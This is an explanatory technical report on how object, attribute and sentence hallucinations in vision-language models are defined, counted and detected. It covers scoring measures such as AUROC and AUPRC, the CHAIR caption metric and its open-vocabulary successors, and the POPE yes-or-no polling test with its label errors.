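# Detecting object and sentence hallucinations in vision-language models

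## What a hallucination is and the units in which it is counted

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and generates text. People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about documents and medical scans, and describe surroundings to users who cannot see them. The output usually reads fluently, but some of it may describe things that the image does not show, which researchers call hallucination. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, trace the term to computer vision, where it was first used almost as praise for programs that could fill in detail missing from a low-resolution image. It later came to mean an error.

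Take a photograph of a woman in a blue apron who stands by a window. A tray in front of her holds one bowl and a knife, and there is a chair to one side with nothing under it. A VLM writes this caption:

> A woman in a red apron stands by the window. Two bowls and a knife lie on the tray. A dog sits under a chair. The tray has room for a cake.

The apron is blue, there is one bowl, and there is no dog. The last sentence is fair because the tray has room and the sentence doesn't describe a cake on it.

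### How a VLM produces text

Most VLMs consist of a vision encoder, a projector and a language-model decoder, connected in sequence (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*). The vision encoder works on the image in small patches and turns them into vectors, which are lists of numbers. The projector converts these vectors into the form in which the language model represents words. The decoder is the language model, a stack of layers. It takes in the image vectors and the prompt, such as "Describe this image in detail", and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The system picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the decoder again. Each new token yₜ comes from the distribution p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where x is the image and the prompt.

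The input therefore includes the model's own earlier words as well as the photograph. After "A dog sits under a", a piece of furniture is a likely next word with almost any photograph. This expectation is called the language prior. Mistakes also affect later words. If the model wrongly writes "dog", it goes on to describe the dog's posture and location. Models that write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text before the final answer, produce it by the same loop.

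A detector can use quantities from each pass through the decoder. Token probability is the probability the decoder assigned to the token it generated. A hidden state is the vector that one layer computes for one token. Attention weights determine how much each image patch and each earlier token contributes to that vector.

### What counts as a hallucination

For generated text in general, Ji and colleagues define hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content". A hallucination is intrinsic when it contradicts the source, and extrinsic when the source neither supports nor contradicts it. With a photograph as the source, the red apron is an intrinsic hallucination. An added claim that the woman is waiting for guests would be extrinsic.

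Most work on VLMs counts both text that the image contradicts and text that it does not support as hallucination. *HalluWord* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of VLM answers with the wrong words marked, does the same, and this report uses the word in that sense. Unsupported text is hard to identify. The two AI models that did the first round of marking for *HalluWord* were told not to mark a detail merely because it is difficult to verify, so some unsupported text will have gone unmarked. A dataset with stricter instructions would show a higher hallucination rate for the same answers.

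Hallucinations differ in what they get wrong. The dog is an object hallucination because the text describes an object that is not in the image. The red apron is an attribute error, since the apron exists but the text gives it the wrong colour. The two bowls are a count error. A relation error misstates how objects are related. *GLSim* (2025), which presents a detector for object hallucinations, gives the example of a caption that says a cat is on a table when the cat is under it.

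Papers define these labels differently, and they differ most on counts. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of objects at the object level, together with their type and location. *VALOR-EVAL* (2024) and *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) both treat it as an attribute. A published rate of "attribute hallucination" may or may not include counting errors, so two such rates are comparable only if their definitions agree.

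The caption also says that the dog is sitting and that it is under a chair, which could count as one error or three. *Hal-Eval* (2024) defines attribute and relation errors as errors about objects that exist in the image, so the dog counts as a single object error. *HalLoc* (2025), a dataset with token-level labels, follows the same rule and leaves out the attributes and relations of an absent object. Both also add a type of error beyond the usual ones. *Hal-Eval* adds invented events, and *HalLoc* adds wrong descriptions of the scene as a whole.

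Most of the research concerns objects because they are easier to evaluate. Chen, Yang and colleagues restrict their study to objects in captions because the true labels are clearest there, and *GLSim* concentrates on objects because there are no comprehensive token-level benchmarks for attributes and relations in free text. A method that detects object hallucinations well may therefore be untested on attributes such as colour.

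Omission is a separate failing, since a caption that leaves out the chair is incomplete but not false. The caption "A woman." contains no hallucination and is nearly useless, which is why *VALOR-EVAL* scores coverage as well as faithfulness. Gains in one tend to reduce the other, so a hallucination rate alone doesn't show whether a model sees better or just writes less. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (Han, Cho and Hong, 2026) kept each caption's opening sentence and cut the caption off at the first later sentence for which the image gave too little support. At the strictest setting, the share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 21.93% to 6.47%, while SPICE, a measure of agreement with human-written captions, hardly changed (21.44 to 21.27).

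The survey by Chen, Min and colleagues also counts errors of world knowledge as hallucinations, but it separates faithfulness (agreement with the input) from factuality (agreement with established knowledge). Their example of a factual error is a model that mistakes a picture of the Louvre for the Egyptian pyramids. To catch this error, a checker has to know what the Louvre looks like, because checking shapes and colours is not enough. Ji and colleagues point out that extrinsic content is not always wrong. For example, a caption may correctly give the year in which the Louvre's glass pyramid opened, though no photograph of the building supports it. Detectors that compare text with an image are of little use on such sentences and work best on claims that a photograph can confirm or refute.

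### The unit changes the verdict

The caption of the woman and the tray has a different error rate for every unit in which one counts.

| Unit | Wrong | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole caption | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Sentence | 3 | 4 | 75% |
| Claim | 3 | 10 | 30% |
| Asserted object (COCO categories) | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Word | 3 | 32 | 9% |

A claim is the smallest statement in a sentence that can be true or false of the image on its own. One reasonable split of the caption gives ten claims: there is a woman, she wears an apron, the apron is red, she stands by the window, a bowl is on the tray, there are two bowls, a knife is on the tray, there is a dog, there is a chair, and the tray has room for a cake. A checker who also lists "the dog sits under the chair" counts four false claims out of eleven. Claims are the most natural unit for meaning, but they are also the least fixed because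 the count depends on how someone splits the caption.

The object row depends on a list of object categories, here COCO's. COCO is a dataset of everyday photographs labelled for 80 object categories, and it supplies most of the ground truth in this field. It has categories for people, bowls, knives, dogs, chairs and cakes, but not for aprons, windows or trays. An object mention is one occurrence of a word that names an object, and the caption has six that are on COCO's list. Five of them place the object in the image: the woman, the bowls, the knife, the dog and the chair. The cake is a non-assertive mention, which names an object without placing it in the image. Of the five asserted objects, only the dog is false. The bowls count as correct because the image contains a bowl, and the red apron isn't checked because aprons aren't on the list.

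The word row counts "red", "Two" and "dog" as wrong, following the rule in *HalluWord*, which marks the smallest word that carries the error. *HalLoc* marks the object along with the wrong property, so "apron" would also count as wrong and the same caption would have a higher rate.

Real data show the same spread. Shi and colleagues collected 9,000 answers from six VLMs to 1,500 questions about images. At least one word was hallucinated in 57.06% of the answers, but only 8.53% of all words were hallucinated. The answers average fewer than ten words, and a single wrong word makes a whole answer count as hallucinated while adding little to the word-level rate. The ranking of models can also depend on the unit. InternVL3.5-4B hallucinated in more of its answers than Qwen3.5-4B (52.13% against 46.87%) but in fewer of its words (6.66% against 7.13%). The Qwen model is therefore better for someone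 who discards every answer containing an error, while an editor who removes individual wrong words would have slightly less to do with the InternVL model.

Han and colleagues found a similar gap for objects in captions by LLaVA-1.5, an open model used in many of these studies. At least one absent object appeared in 21.93% of its captions, and 7.07% of its object mentions were false. They also split the captions at full stops into what they call claims, which are sentences by the definition above. In opening sentences, 4.12% of object mentions were false, and 6.67% of the sentences that named any object contained a false one. From the fourth sentence on, these rates were 17.92% and 19.90%. Longer captions thus have both more chances for error and a higher error rate per mention, so comparing whole-caption rates between models that write short and long captions mixes the effects of length with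 differences in how well the models recognize objects.

The field has moved to smaller units over time. *HalluScope* (2026) describes early work that split model outputs into clauses, sentences or claims, and later work that labels single tokens. Smaller units show the reader where the error is. They also make errors a small share of the units counted, which matters a good deal when scoring a detector.

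### Measuring a model and flagging an error

A benchmark measures how often a model hallucinates, as a rate over many images. A detector scores or flags one mention, word, claim or sentence in a single output, such as a mention of a dog that may not be in the image. Chen, Min and colleagues distinguish evaluation from detection in this way, and add that each depends on the other, because measuring a hallucination rate in free text requires some way to find the errors, and testing a detector requires labelled errors.

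A checker can get the hallucination rate right and still be wrong about which objects are hallucinated. Suppose that, of the five asserted objects, it flags the chair, which is in the image, and passes the dog, which is not. Its reported rate of one in five is still correct. Over thousands of captions, false alarms and misses may cancel out in this way and leave a usable average, but that average doesn't help a person who has to decide whether there is a dog in the room.

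The two tasks also differ in the evidence available. Someone measuring a model can choose photographs that people have already labelled and compare the text with the labels. A detector in everyday use has a new photograph without labels, so its evidence must come from the image, a second model, or signals inside the VLM that generated the text.

### Scoring a detector

A detector usually gives each item a score, which is higher when the item is more likely to be hallucinated, and flags the items that score above a threshold. Here are invented scores for the five asserted objects.

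| Object | In the photograph? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| chair | yes | 0.70 |
| dog | no | 0.60 |
| bowls | yes | 0.35 |
| knife | yes | 0.20 |
| woman | yes | 0.05 |

With the threshold at 0.5, the detector flags the chair and the dog. The dog is a true positive (TP), the chair a false positive (FP), and the other three are true negatives (TN). There is no false negative (FN), that is, no hallucination without a flag. The standard measures follow:

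- **Precision**, the share of flags that are right, is TP / (TP + FP) = 1/2.
- **Recall**, the share of hallucinations that get a flag, is TP / (TP + FN) = 1/1.
- **F1**, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) = 2/3.
- **False-positive rate**, the share of correct items that get a flag, is FP / (FP + TN) = 1/4.

All four measures change with the threshold. At 0.65 the detector flags only the chair, and precision, recall and F1 drop to zero. Researchers therefore also report measures that cover every threshold.

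AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold falls. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated item scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counted as half. Here, one object is hallucinated and four are correct, which makes four pairs. The hallucinated dog (0.60) scores higher than the woman (0.05), the knife (0.20) and the bowls (0.35), but lower than the chair (0.70). It scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

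AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall. Average precision, a common way to compute it, is the mean of the precision at each hallucinated item in the ranked list. The only hallucinated item here is the dog, ranked second behind the chair, so the precision there is 1/2 and the AUPRC is 0.5. The baseline for guessing is the hallucination rate, which is 0.2 for these five objects.

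ROC and precision-recall plots can give very different impressions when hallucinations are rare. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots can mislead readers about imbalanced data, because a low false-positive rate looks better than it is. For example, if 850 of 10,000 words are hallucinated, about the rate in *HalluWord*, a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false-positive rate catches 680 of them but also flags 915 of the 9,150 correct words. Its precision is therefore only 43%, and its F1 is 0.56. Accuracy is also misleading here, since a detector that never flags anything would be right on 91.5% of the words.

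Published detectors show the same pattern. Averaged over five VLMs, the best detector that Shi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.96 and an average precision of 0.75. Guessing would give an average precision of about 0.09, so 0.75 is far better than chance, but it is well below what an AUROC of 0.96 suggests. *HALP* (2026) tests whether a detector can predict a hallucination before the VLM writes any tokens. The AUROC was above 0.89 on seven of eight models. At the thresholds with the best F1, the detectors caught 57% to 80% of hallucinations, with a precision of 48% to 57%. If a system refused to answer on every such warning, about half of its refusals would be unnecessary.

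AUPRC has its own weakness, because the score expected from guessing equals the hallucination rate and so varies between models. In the captions that Chen, Yang and colleagues studied, the hallucination rate ran from 15.1% of scored objects for one model to 26.2% for another. An AUPRC of 0.26 is therefore modestly better than guessing on the first model but no better than guessing on the second. Interpreting an AUPRC requires knowing the hallucination rate, which depends on the unit being counted.

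## Checking the objects in a caption against a list, from 2018

Captioning programs in 2018 typically wrote one short sentence per photograph. Researchers scored the sentence by its similarity to captions people had written for the same photograph, using measures such as CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE. A caption can score well on these measures and still name something that isn't in the photograph. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, give the example of a photograph of a woman talking on a cell phone. One program wrote that she was sitting on a bench, although there was no bench, and got a CIDEr score of 0.87. Another wrote only that she was talking on a cell phone and got 0.54.

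CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) checks the objects in a caption against a list of the objects in the photograph. Papers from November 2026 still report CHAIR scores.

### How CHAIR works

CHAIR needs no model, only word lists and labelled photographs:

1. Software splits the caption into words and makes plurals singular, so "bowls" becomes "bowl".
2. A synonym list maps the words to the 80 COCO categories. "Player" becomes "person", for example. Words without a category, such as "apron", drop out. A rule for two-word names keeps "hot dog" from counting as a dog.
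3. The ground truth for the photograph combines COCO's own object labels with every object that people named in their captions of it.
4. A mention counts as hallucinated if its category is missing from that combined list.

The ground truth needs both COCO's object labels and human captions. COCO has a label for dining tables but not for coffee tables or side tables, which people also call "tables". Human captions leave out many objects that are plainly visible. When Rohrbach and colleagues used either source alone, the hallucination rate came out too high.

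The metric has two versions:

- **CHAIRᵢ** (per instance) = mentions of absent objects / all object mentions
- **CHAIRₛ** (per sentence) = sentences that name an absent object / all sentences

The caption of the woman and the tray has six mentions of objects on COCO's list. Two of these objects, the dog and the cake, are not in the photograph, so CHAIRᵢ is 2/6, or 33%. The cake shouldn't count because it is a non-assertive mention, but matching words against a list cannot detect this.

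The value of CHAIRₛ depends on what counts as a sentence. Captions in 2018 averaged about nine words, so a caption and a sentence were the same thing. VLMs now write whole paragraphs, and papers usually compute CHAIRₛ over whole captions but keep the old name, so their scores measure something different from those of 2018. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), for instance, defines "sentence-level" CHAIR as the share of captions that mention an object absent from the image, and allows captions of up to 512 tokens. The example scores 2/4, or 50%, when counted by sentence and 100% when counted by caption.

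### The experiments of 2018

Rohrbach and colleagues tested a range of captioning models on COCO photographs outside the training set. Depending on the model, between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions named an object that wasn't in the photograph. Neural Baby Talk, which builds its sentences around the output of an object detector, had the lowest rate. Rates mostly rose on a harder test, in which the captions combined objects that had never appeared together in training. TopDown, a model with attention over image regions, rose from 8.4% to 11.3%.

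Training a model to score well on CIDEr often made hallucination worse. When TopDown was trained by reinforcement learning with CIDEr as the reward, its CIDEr score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but its CHAIRₛ also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%. A likely reason is that CIDEr penalizes a wrong object too little when the rest of the sentence matches. However, a simpler model without attention improved slightly on both metrics.

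Dai, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison in *Plausible May Not Be Faithful*, using larger models trained on millions of image-text pairs. About 10% of the models' captions still named an absent object. For one model, VinVL Base, CIDEr training raised the rate only from 10.0% to 10.9% on COCO, but from 21.2% to 32.1% on photographs with unfamiliar kinds of object. For OFA Large, it lowered the rate on COCO and raised it on the photographs with unfamiliar objects. Better pretraining thus reduced the problem mainly when the test images resembled the training data.

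### Language priors as a cause

A model may name an absent object because it misreads the image or because the word fits the sentence. To separate these causes, Rohrbach and colleagues trained two more models. One predicted objects from the image alone, and the other predicted the next word from the earlier words alone. They checked which would have made the same mistake. In one case, a captioning model wrote "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork" about a plate with no fork. The language model's top guess for the last word was "fork", while the image model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table.

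They next removed parts of TopDown one at a time, which gave five versions with a CHAIRₛ between 10.8% and 25.7%. The versions that hallucinated more made errors closer to the language model's guesses, and the others made errors closer to the image model's. The same pattern appeared during training in the one model they followed, whose early errors resembled the language model's and whose later errors resembled the image model's. Most models hallucinated a dining table more often than any other object, frequently after words like "sitting" or "top". Five variants of one design are limited evidence for a general claim, but later work on VLMs suggests the same.

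Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, found that about half of the hallucinated objects in each image's captions by four VLMs from 2023 were among COCO's ten most frequent categories. Earlier words in the caption also affect which objects a model hallucinates. Datta and Sundararaman (2025), in *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities*, looked up the object that most often accompanies each object already named. These objects made up 20% of the hallucinated objects in captions by LLaVA and 16% in those by another VLM, mPLUG-Owl.

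These counts alone don't prove that language causes the hallucinations, since a vision encoder could also learn to expect common objects and familiar pairs. *VALOR-EVAL* includes a test on images chosen to show an object without its usual companion. LLaVA-1.5 named 84.5% of objects correctly on random images and 72.1% on the chosen ones. The drop was only two to three points for InstructBLIP and GPT-4V. The chosen images also contained more objects, which may explain part of the difference. *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) provides more direct evidence by measuring how strongly each token depends on the image. In 5,000 captions by Qwen2.5-VL-3B, tokens for absent objects depended on the image significantly less than tokens for objects that were present.

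### Agreement with human ratings

Rohrbach and colleagues also asked people to rate captions from five models for 500 photographs, on a scale from 1 to 5, with three raters for each photograph. CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.282 with the ratings. Adding one minus CHAIR to the CIDEr score raised the correlation to about 0.32, and the correlations for METEOR and SPICE rose by similar amounts. CHAIR therefore measures something that people care about and the older measures miss, but the gain is small and even the combined score predicts the ratings poorly.

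### Prompts and caption length

CHAIR became much harder to interpret when models began writing longer captions. Li and colleagues gave five VLMs two prompts with almost the same meaning, "Generate a short caption of the image" and "Provide a brief description of the given image".

| Model | Words (short caption) | CHAIRₛ | Words (brief description) | CHAIRₛ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 35.8 | 25.4% | 98.5 | 76.8% |
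| LLaVA | 64.3 | 32.7% | 90.7 | 62.7% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 11.6 | 15.0% | 45.7 | 36.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 24.7 | 9.5% | 116.2 | 31.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 8.5 | 3.7% | 7.5 | 3.4% |

Changing the prompt roughly doubled or tripled the rate for four of the five models and changed their ranking. LLaVA did worse than mPLUG-Owl with one prompt and better with the other. InstructBLIP's rate was 3.4%, but its captions averaged only 7.5 words, which left little room for error. Length doesn't fully explain the differences, because MiniGPT-4 wrote the longest descriptions and had less than half of mPLUG-Owl's rate. CHAIRᵢ also varied with the prompt, ranging from 10.5% to 18.8% for LLaVA across four similar prompts. Li and colleagues responded with POPE, a test that replaces the caption with yes-or-no questions.

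Part of the length effect is arithmetic. If each mention has an independent chance p of being false, a caption with n mentions contains at least one false object with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 7%, this probability is 20% for three mentions and 44% for eight. CHAIRᵢ avoids this because it divides by the number of mentions, but it still rises with length because later mentions are wrong more often than early ones.

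Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, tested LLaVA-1.5 on the same 400 photographs with the same prompt and changed only the maximum caption length. With a limit of 64 tokens, the model had a CHAIRₛ of 28.0% and a CHAIRᵢ of 10.7%. With 128 tokens, the figures were 51.3% and 17.9%.

### Why short captions score well, and how coverage helps

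A model can improve its CHAIR score just by naming the one or two most obvious objects and stopping. This matters most for methods that aim to reduce hallucination, since a lower score may come from naming fewer objects or from recognizing them better.

The method that Sandhu and colleagues propose reduces object hallucinations but also shortens captions, and the two effects are hard to separate. They retrained 32 of the model's attention heads, the units that compute attention weights, and made object words less likely whenever these heads gave little weight to the image. CHAIRₛ fell from 37.0% to 23.0%, but the average caption also shrank from 61.1 words to 29.6. When both versions were limited to 64 tokens, the rate still fell, from 28.0% to 21.5%, so cutting captions off at a maximum length cannot explain the whole gain. But the new captions were still much shorter (27.9 words against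 49.5). Sandhu and colleagues say the most important missing check is a comparison at equal length, with human ratings.

Shorter captions do not always score better, however. *BTS* (2026) tests a decoding method that contrasts the model's predictions with those it makes without the image. With this method, captions were 16% shorter but CHAIRᵢ was worse.

The usual remedy is to report coverage, also called object recall, the share of the objects in the image that the caption names. Suppose the labels for the example photograph list a person, a bowl, a knife and a chair. The long caption names all four and has a recall of 100%, while the caption "A woman." has a perfect CHAIR score but a recall of 25%. In the experiment by Sandhu and colleagues, recall fell from 78% to 70%, a loss that the CHAIR scores alone would not have shown.

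Two sets of captions can also have similar CHAIR scores but very different recall. *ICL-R* (2026) presents a method that imitates the effect of putting worked examples in the prompt. The method raised the recall of the open model Idefics2 from 27.2% to 46.0%, while its CHAIRₛ only rose from 2.8% to 3.1%. The unmodified model therefore scores slightly better on CHAIRₛ, although it leaves out nearly three quarters of the objects.

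Some papers combine precision and recall in one number. *Attention Reallocation* (2025) reports an F1 score for objects alongside CHAIR, and also compares methods at settings where their F1 scores are equal. This is fairer than comparing CHAIR alone, because a method can't score better just by leaving objects out.

### Beyond 80 categories

Coverage does not account for the objects that CHAIR never checks. COCO has no category for guitars or shoes, so a caption can invent either without being penalized. Datta and Sundararaman listed the objects in 100 LLaVA captions by hand and found that rule-based matching of the kind CHAIR uses detected only 59% of them. Adding a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, to extract objects raised this to 100%, with a precision of 97%. The mistakes included counting "night" in "night scene" as an object.

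The synonym list is also coarse. "Goose" and "duck" both map to "bird", so a caption that calls a goose a duck passes. Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations*, built OpenCHAIR to deal with both problems. A language model wrote captions about varied objects, and an image generator produced a picture for each, giving about 5,000 images with some 2,400 types of object. To score a new caption for one of these images, software extracts the caption's objects and asks a language model whether an image with the original caption would contain each one.

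People then checked more than 400 verdicts for each metric. On captions by the model BLIP2, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on real objects and on hallucinated ones) was 0.945 for OpenCHAIR and 0.844 for CHAIR. OpenCHAIR also scored higher on the three other models. Each metric ran on its own images, though, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. The image generator may also add things that the original caption doesn't mention, and OpenCHAIR then penalizes a model for correctly naming them. The version that *AdaIAT* (2026) uses lets the language model answer "uncertain" and leaves those objects out of the rate.

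ALOHa, by Petryk, Chan and colleagues (2024), scores objects by degree of similarity instead of giving a yes-or-no verdict. A language model extracts objects from the caption together with their descriptions, such as "red apron", and leaves out those that the caption marks as uncertain. The reference list comes from human captions and an object detector. Another model turns each phrase into a vector, and the Hungarian algorithm pairs caption objects with reference objects to maximize their total similarity. An object with a poor match gets a low score, so if the reference is a dog, "wolf" scores higher than "potato". The lowest object score becomes the score of the caption.

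CHAIR detects wrong objects better than ALOHa when every possible error is on its fixed list, but worse when photographs contain objects outside COCO's categories. Petryk and colleagues tested how often each metric identifies the wrong object in a caption that contains one. On photographs with objects beyond COCO, ALOHa succeeded in 45% of cases and CHAIR in 14%. On FOIL, a dataset whose creators made errors by swapping one COCO object for a similar one, CHAIR succeeded in 79% of cases and ALOHa in 40%.

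### Adding attributes and relations

AMBER (Wang, Wang et al., 2023) keeps CHAIR's word matching but uses a longer object list and also measures coverage, the share of an image's annotated objects that a description mentions. Annotators marked all the visible objects in 1,004 images, including background such as carpet and floor, which gave 337 object types. They also listed absent objects that a model would be likely to hallucinate in each image. On average, 4.6% of the objects in a description by GPT-4V, the strongest model at the time, were false, against 5.5% for Qwen-VL. But more of GPT-4V's descriptions contained at least one false object (30.7% against 23.6%), probably because they mentioned more objects. They covered 67.1% of the annotated objects, and Qwen-VL's covered 49.4%.

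AMBER also tests attributes and relations, but only with yes-or-no questions, because a free description may not mention them. The word matching still makes mistakes, and may, for example, count the "water" in "water bottle" as a hallucinated object.

*VALOR-EVAL* checks attributes and relations in the description itself. GPT-4 extracts statements about objects, colours, counts, positions and relative sizes, and matches them with human annotations of 211 images. Faithfulness is the share of extracted statements that match, and coverage is the share of annotated items that the description includes. In the example caption, "red apron" would not match an annotated blue apron, an error that CHAIR cannot detect.

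Its results show that the two scores can differ widely. For objects, Emu2 had a faithfulness of 94.2% and a coverage of 14.1%, while GPT-4V had 61.6% and 38.8%. Which model is better depends on whether the user minds false statements or omissions more.

The paper also compares its GPT-4 matching with the original CHAIR on 20 COCO images. CHAIR found 5.9% of the hallucinated objects in GPT-4V's captions, and the new method found 82.4%. Those percentages equal 1/17 and 14/17, so there were probably only about 17 such objects. The sample is tiny, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance. It suggests that CHAIR misses most of the false objects in captions with a rich vocabulary. The new method depends on GPT-4, however, so GPT-4's errors affect the score.

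### CHAIR scores of recent models

Scores from before 2023 are for models that write one-sentence captions, and are now mainly of historical interest. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) uses a typical current set-up: 500 random COCO photographs, the prompt "Describe this image in detail", and a limit of 140 tokens. Other papers use a different limit or prompt. Samples of this size also give imprecise scores. With 400 photographs, Sandhu and colleagues report a CHAIRₛ of 37.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 32.3% to 41.8%.

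The study of internal signals by Chen, Yang and colleagues has some of the most useful recent figures, because it applies the same CHAIR labels to old and new models on the same 5,000 photographs. It counts only the first mention of each object and leaves out words that CHAIR regularly gets wrong, such as "orange", which can mean the colour rather than the fruit.

| Model | Share of objects that CHAIR flags |
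|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 26.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 25.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.8% |
| InternVL2-8B | 18.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 15.1% |

The newer models do better, but CHAIR still flags between a seventh and a fifth of the objects they name. Annotators overlook objects and the word matching makes errors, so some of those flags will be wrong and the true rates are uncertain.

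Comparisons across papers are much less reliable. InstructBLIP has the worst rate in this table, at 26.2%, but it had the best in the experiment by Li and colleagues, with a CHAIRᵢ of 2.5%. *When Instruction-Visual Binding Weakens* (2026) reports a CHAIRᵢ of 14.2% for InstructBLIP, even after a correction meant to reduce hallucination. LLaVA-1.5 has a CHAIRₛ of 20.4% in *Beyond Global Editing* (2026) but 51.3% in the 128-token test by Sandhu and colleagues.

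AMBER scores also vary between papers. *SAKED* (2026) finds at least one hallucination in 22.4% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, compared with 16.1% for Qwen2.5-VL and 14.5% for InternVL3. Wang and colleagues had measured 36.4% for LLaVA-1.5 on the same benchmark. The two results for LLaVA-1.5 differ by 14 points, more than the 7.9 points between LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3 in *SAKED*.

Reporting scores at several lengths makes such gaps easier to explain. *VIGOR* (2026) does this for LLaDA-V and Lumina-DiMOO, two diffusion models, which can fill in a caption's words in varying order instead of left to right. Its method changes that order so that words with stronger support in the image come first. Averaged over limits of 64 and 512 tokens, CHAIRₛ fell by 6.5 points for both models. The improvement was especially large at 64 tokens, so a score at either limit alone would have given a different impression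 of the method's effect.

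## Asking the model yes-or-no questions, from 2023

A CHAIR score depends on how long the caption is and on how well software picks out the objects mentioned in it. Researchers can avoid both problems by choosing an object themselves and asking the model a yes-or-no question about it. This is called polling. Li and colleagues built the best-known polling test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), and most later tests either copy its design or try to correct it.

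### How POPE works

Every question has the form "Is there a dog in the image?", with a different object each time. The test uses 500 photographs from COCO's validation set, each with more than three labelled objects, and six questions per photograph. Three questions name objects that COCO's labels list, so the right answer is "yes". The other three name objects without a label, so the right answer is "no". Li and colleagues chose the absent objects in three ways, which gives three sets (or splits) of 3,000 questions:

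- **Random**: any of the 80 COCO categories without a label in the photograph.
- **Popular**: the absent categories that are most frequent in the whole dataset.
- **Adversarial**: the absent categories that most often accompany the objects in the photograph.

For the photograph of the woman and the tray, a random question might be about a zebra, a popular one about a car, and an adversarial one about a fork. The questions whose correct answer is "yes" are the same in all three splits.

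The popular split is based on the finding that about half of the objects hallucinated in captions are among COCO's ten most frequent categories. The adversarial split is based on a similar finding about objects that often appear together. When a photograph showed a dining table, 56% to 66% of the hallucinated objects were among the ten that most often appear with one. Questions only about uncommon objects, such as zebras, would miss the errors that models are most likely to make.

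The main score is F1, with "yes" as the positive answer. A true positive is a present object that the model says is present, and a false positive is a hallucination, an absent object that the model says is present. In scoring hallucination detectors, by contrast, a positive is an item flagged as hallucinated.

### Models that almost always say yes

In the first results, three of the five models were strongly biased towards answering "yes". The table gives each model's F1, with its share of "yes" answers in brackets.

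| Model | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| mPLUG-Owl | 68.06 (96%) | 66.79 (99%) | 66.82 (99%) |
| LLaVA | 68.65 (95%) | 67.72 (97%) | 66.98 (99%) |
| MultiModal-GPT | 66.68 (100%) | 66.67 (100%) | 66.67 (100%) |
| MiniGPT-4 | 78.86 (55%) | 72.21 (64%) | 71.37 (67%) |
| InstructBLIP | 89.29 (55%) | 83.45 (63%) | 78.45 (69%) |

A program that always answers "yes" without looking at the image has a recall of 100% and a precision of 50%, so its F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or 66.7%. On the random split, mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" to 96% of the questions and had an F1 of 68.06%, barely higher than this program's. An F1 in the high sixties is therefore little evidence that a model can recognize objects, and a POPE score should be reported with the share of "yes" answers. The two less biased models also answered "yes" more often as the absent objects became more plausible.

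The bias also weakens one argument for polling, that POPE depends less on wording than CHAIR does. Li and colleagues tested this by trying four versions of the question on LLaVA. The F1 varied only from 66.67 to 68.65, much less than LLaVA's CHAIRᵢ did between caption prompts. But LLaVA answered "yes" to nearly every question, and a model that does so scores about 66.7 with any wording. A model that answered "no" more often would provide a better test.

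POPE also covers at most 12 of the 80 object categories for each photograph across its three splits. In *THRONE*, Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced POPE-C, which covers all 80 categories on 5,000 COCO photographs. The precision of an early LLaVA model fell from 58.0% on POPE to 7.7% on POPE-C, and its F1 fell from 73.0 to 14.3. For the later LLaVA-1.5, precision fell from 81.9% to 58.7%. Most categories are absent from any given photograph, so a model that often answers "yes" produces many more false positives than true positives. POPE hides this imbalance because the correct answer is "yes" for half of its questions.

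### Errors in the labels

POPE relies on COCO's labels being correct. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people relabel all 500 photographs and agree on "yes", "no" or "ambiguous" for every question.

| POPE's label | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Yes (same in all splits) | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| No, random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| No, popular | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| No, adversarial | 2.2% | 7.3% |
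| No, all splits | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Nearly a quarter of the "yes" labels were wrong or doubtful. Most of the wrong ones named an object similar or related to the one in the photograph, such as a motorcycle for a scooter, or a laptop for a mouse and keyboard. Wrong "no" labels came from objects that are easy to overlook, such as people behind glass or a thin strip of carrot in a coleslaw. The adversarial split has more doubtful "no" labels than the random one, probably because an object that usually accompanies the others is more likely to be somewhere in the picture. The ambiguous cases depend on definitions. For instance, COCO's annotators disagreed on whether a teddy bear counts as a bear.

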